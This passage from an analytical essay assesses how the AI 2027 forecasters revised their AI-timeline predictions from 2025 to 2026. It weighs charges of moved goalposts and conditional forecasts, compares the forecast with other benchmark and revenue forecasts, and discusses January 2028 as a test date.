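The authors' record roughly fits that finding. A trial with 16 developers, using the tools of early 2025, helped move Lifland's median by two years. Much stronger evidence in the spring and summer of 2026, when coding agents were improving quickly and their revenue was rising sharply, moved the medians for automated coding by about two years in total, which was too little. But it is easy to call evidence weak or strong in hindsight. Most of Lifland's 2025 move may also have been a reaction to real errors in the model.

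On balance, the criticism that the forecasters reacted too slowly in 2026 is better supported than the criticism that they overreacted. The charge of overreaction is weaker for 2025, because correcting a bug is different from overreacting to news.

### The case that the goalposts moved

The goalposts could have moved without anyone acting in bad faith. In April 2025 the team's main forecast was for a superhuman coder (SC). From that December it was for an automated coder (AC), and in November 2026 it was for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). Anyone judging whether the forecast was right must therefore choose a milestone first, and that choice can shift the forecast date by decades. In its December 2025 announcement, AI Futures Project cited a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecast for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

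The dates also leave so much room that a critic could fairly ask what would have to happen for the authors to be wrong. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, the scenario's title was right. If that happens in 2030, the authors can point out that their medians were always later than 2027. Lifland's original 80% interval for SC started in 2026 and included 2050. In early 2026 he could truthfully tell AXRP that the medians had moved by one to three years and that the most likely years had hardly changed. If a government intervenes, the forecast no longer applies.

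The best reply to the charge of moved goalposts is that most of this leeway was public from the start. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the AI Alignment Forum copy of the April 2025 forecast, gives the forecasters' medians and intervals, and Alexander explained on launch day why the medians differed from the 2027 in the scenario's title. The forecasters had medians later than 2027 before that year began to look doubtful. A very wide interval is hard to prove wrong, but publishing one is still right if the forecaster is that unsure.

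The authors have also made it easy to criticize them for their old statements. Their history quotes Kokotajlo directly for most entries since 2020 and notes where he was answering a question about something other than TED-AI. When they graded the scenario, they put the less flattering average first.

Kokotajlo also followed the tests on revenue and coding uplift that he had announced in December 2025. By April, Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, as AI Futures Project noted when it moved the dates earlier. In August the team rebuilt the forecast around uplift. The tests were loose, but people moving goalposts don't usually announce beforehand which way they will move them.

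### Which changes made failure harder to detect

Replacing SC with the easier AC made failure somewhat harder to detect, because it hid part of the delay. AC's definition also depends on whether a company "would rather" lose its engineers than its AI, which outsiders can't observe, whereas SC's definition at least contained numbers. The damage was limited because the December model also produced a date for SC, and the authors used that date to compare the model with April's.

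Readers can't easily convert one milestone's date into another's. In early 2026 Lifland's medians for AC and TED-AI were about three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about a year and a quarter. He explained on AXRP that adding two distributions with long tails pushes the combined median later. A team that changes its main milestone therefore needs to keep publishing forecasts for the old one.

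The move to SAR in November 2026 did the opposite, because SAR is harder to reach than AC and the new date was less than 14 months away. Forecasters who wanted to protect their reputations could have kept their dates around 2030 and waited. The "After All" in the update's title claims some credit for the scenario's year that the authors' medians never justified. But outsiders will be able to check the new forecast much sooner than the one it replaced, provided they can learn what AI companies have built.

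The condition that nothing slows AI down is a more serious problem. Lifland and Jurkovic had set a similar condition at launch, yet the Alignment Forum copy describes the all-things-considered forecast as allowing for geopolitics and the wider economy. A reader in April 2025 could not have known which kind of forecast the medians represented. The August update settled the question, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* openly states that the authors edited their older supporting documents to match. The edits made the documents consistent, but they also make it harder for later readers to see what was originally forecast.

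In November the authors forecast a SAR in 2027 assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and in the same update they called for such a slowdown. They have good reasons both to forecast what is technically possible and to want a pause. But if anybody follows their advice, it may never be clear whether the forecast was right. People could dispute whether a modest slowdown in 2027 was substantial, and the authors would have an interest in saying that it was. They could avoid this by also publishing a probability without the condition, which people could score whatever governments did.

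The other changes matter less. The August grading dropped old predictions, which made its score hard to compare with February's, but the authors listed what they had removed. Adding uplift and revenue to the model didn't hide a failed method, since time horizons had been rising quickly and the model still uses them.

Taken together, the changes don't look like an attempt to avoid being wrong. The condition is the one that could have that effect anyway.

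### How other forecasts did

Forecasts of the steps toward AGI can already be scored, although it is too early to score predicted dates for AGI itself. In October, Todd (2026) scored such forecasts for the previous 18 months in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

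| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
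| Leading company's revenue (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by December 2027.

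Todd called *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, since events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The authors estimated that range themselves, so his verdict isn't independent of theirs. His comparison with other forecasts is more useful. Most were too slow, often by years, while the scenario was somewhat too fast overall and too slow on revenue. He also points out that the scenario showed its authors' most likely path, which was earlier than their medians, so its accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the medians were accurate.

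The measured pace of progress raises a doubt about the 2025 revisions. In January 2026 Kokotajlo expected AC in late 2029 and Lifland expected it in early 2032, but simply stretching the scenario to match that pace gave a date in 2027 or early 2028. If AC arrives by then, the original scenario will have been a better guide than the more careful forecasts that replaced it.

The answer depends on how well benchmarks and revenue predict automated research. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, so the results in Todd's table favour them. But it also observed that Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about AGI largely because they interpret benchmark scores differently, so high scores alone can't settle their dispute.

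Todd's mistakes resemble the authors'. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Kokotajlo similarly allowed for a slowdown that December, when he thought one was more likely than not within a year or two. The fast trend continued in both cases. Hedging between two trends is sensible when both are plausible, but the forecast will look too cautious if the faster trend continues.

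Todd's formal forecasts also included ranges, so they offer a small test of his calibration. Three of the five outcomes he scored were within his range or on course to be, and in both misses he had predicted much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. Telling bad luck from bad judgement would take dozens of such forecasts, which the AI Futures Project could publish about the next year of progress.

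### January 2028 as a test

In June 2025 a LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people focused on AI doom should pause and seriously reconsider if 2028 arrived and the situation felt "basically like it does today". The author compared this to a stop-loss order, which investors place in advance to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, because they may not trust their judgement later.

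One writer worried that AGI would always seem to be just around the corner, and likened talk of AI risk to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise endlessly in pitch but actually repeats. The writer also saw that if the events of *AI 2027* didn't happen, somebody could excuse the failed forecast by arguing that the scenario had prevented them by going viral.

The time left until Kokotajlo's forecast dates has both shrunk and grown, whereas it would have stayed about the same if he had only kept repeating that AGI was a few years away. His median stayed at 2027 from the end of 2022 to January 2025, so the time left fell by about two years. He put TED-AI a little over three years away when AI 2027 was published, almost five years away in January 2026, and under two and a half years away that August.

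The first reply to the post objected that 2028 was the wrong date. The commenter thought most people with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and recalled that the *AI 2027* team itself put more probability on 2029 than on 2027. That recollection doesn't match the team's statement that 2027 was its most likely year. But the objection was sound, because a forecaster with a median in the 2030s expects nothing decisive by January 2028, so a quiet 2027 would hardly count against the forecast.

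The November 2026 update made January 2028 a fair date on which to hold the authors to account, because they now say that a SAR is more likely than not in 2027. Suppose a sceptic gives a SAR a 10% chance of arriving by the end of that year. If none arrives, the result favours the sceptic over a forecaster who said 20% by only 0.9 to 0.8, but over one who said 60% by 0.9 to 0.4, or more than two to one. If a SAR does arrive, the result favours the forecaster who said 60% by six to one. Neither result could settle the argument about short timelines by itself.

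The proposal's wording would still cause problems. AI in late 2026 plainly differs from AI in June 2025, so almost anyone could say the situation no longer feels the same, even if no company is close to a SAR. In January 2028, it would be more useful to ask the narrower question of whether a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone.
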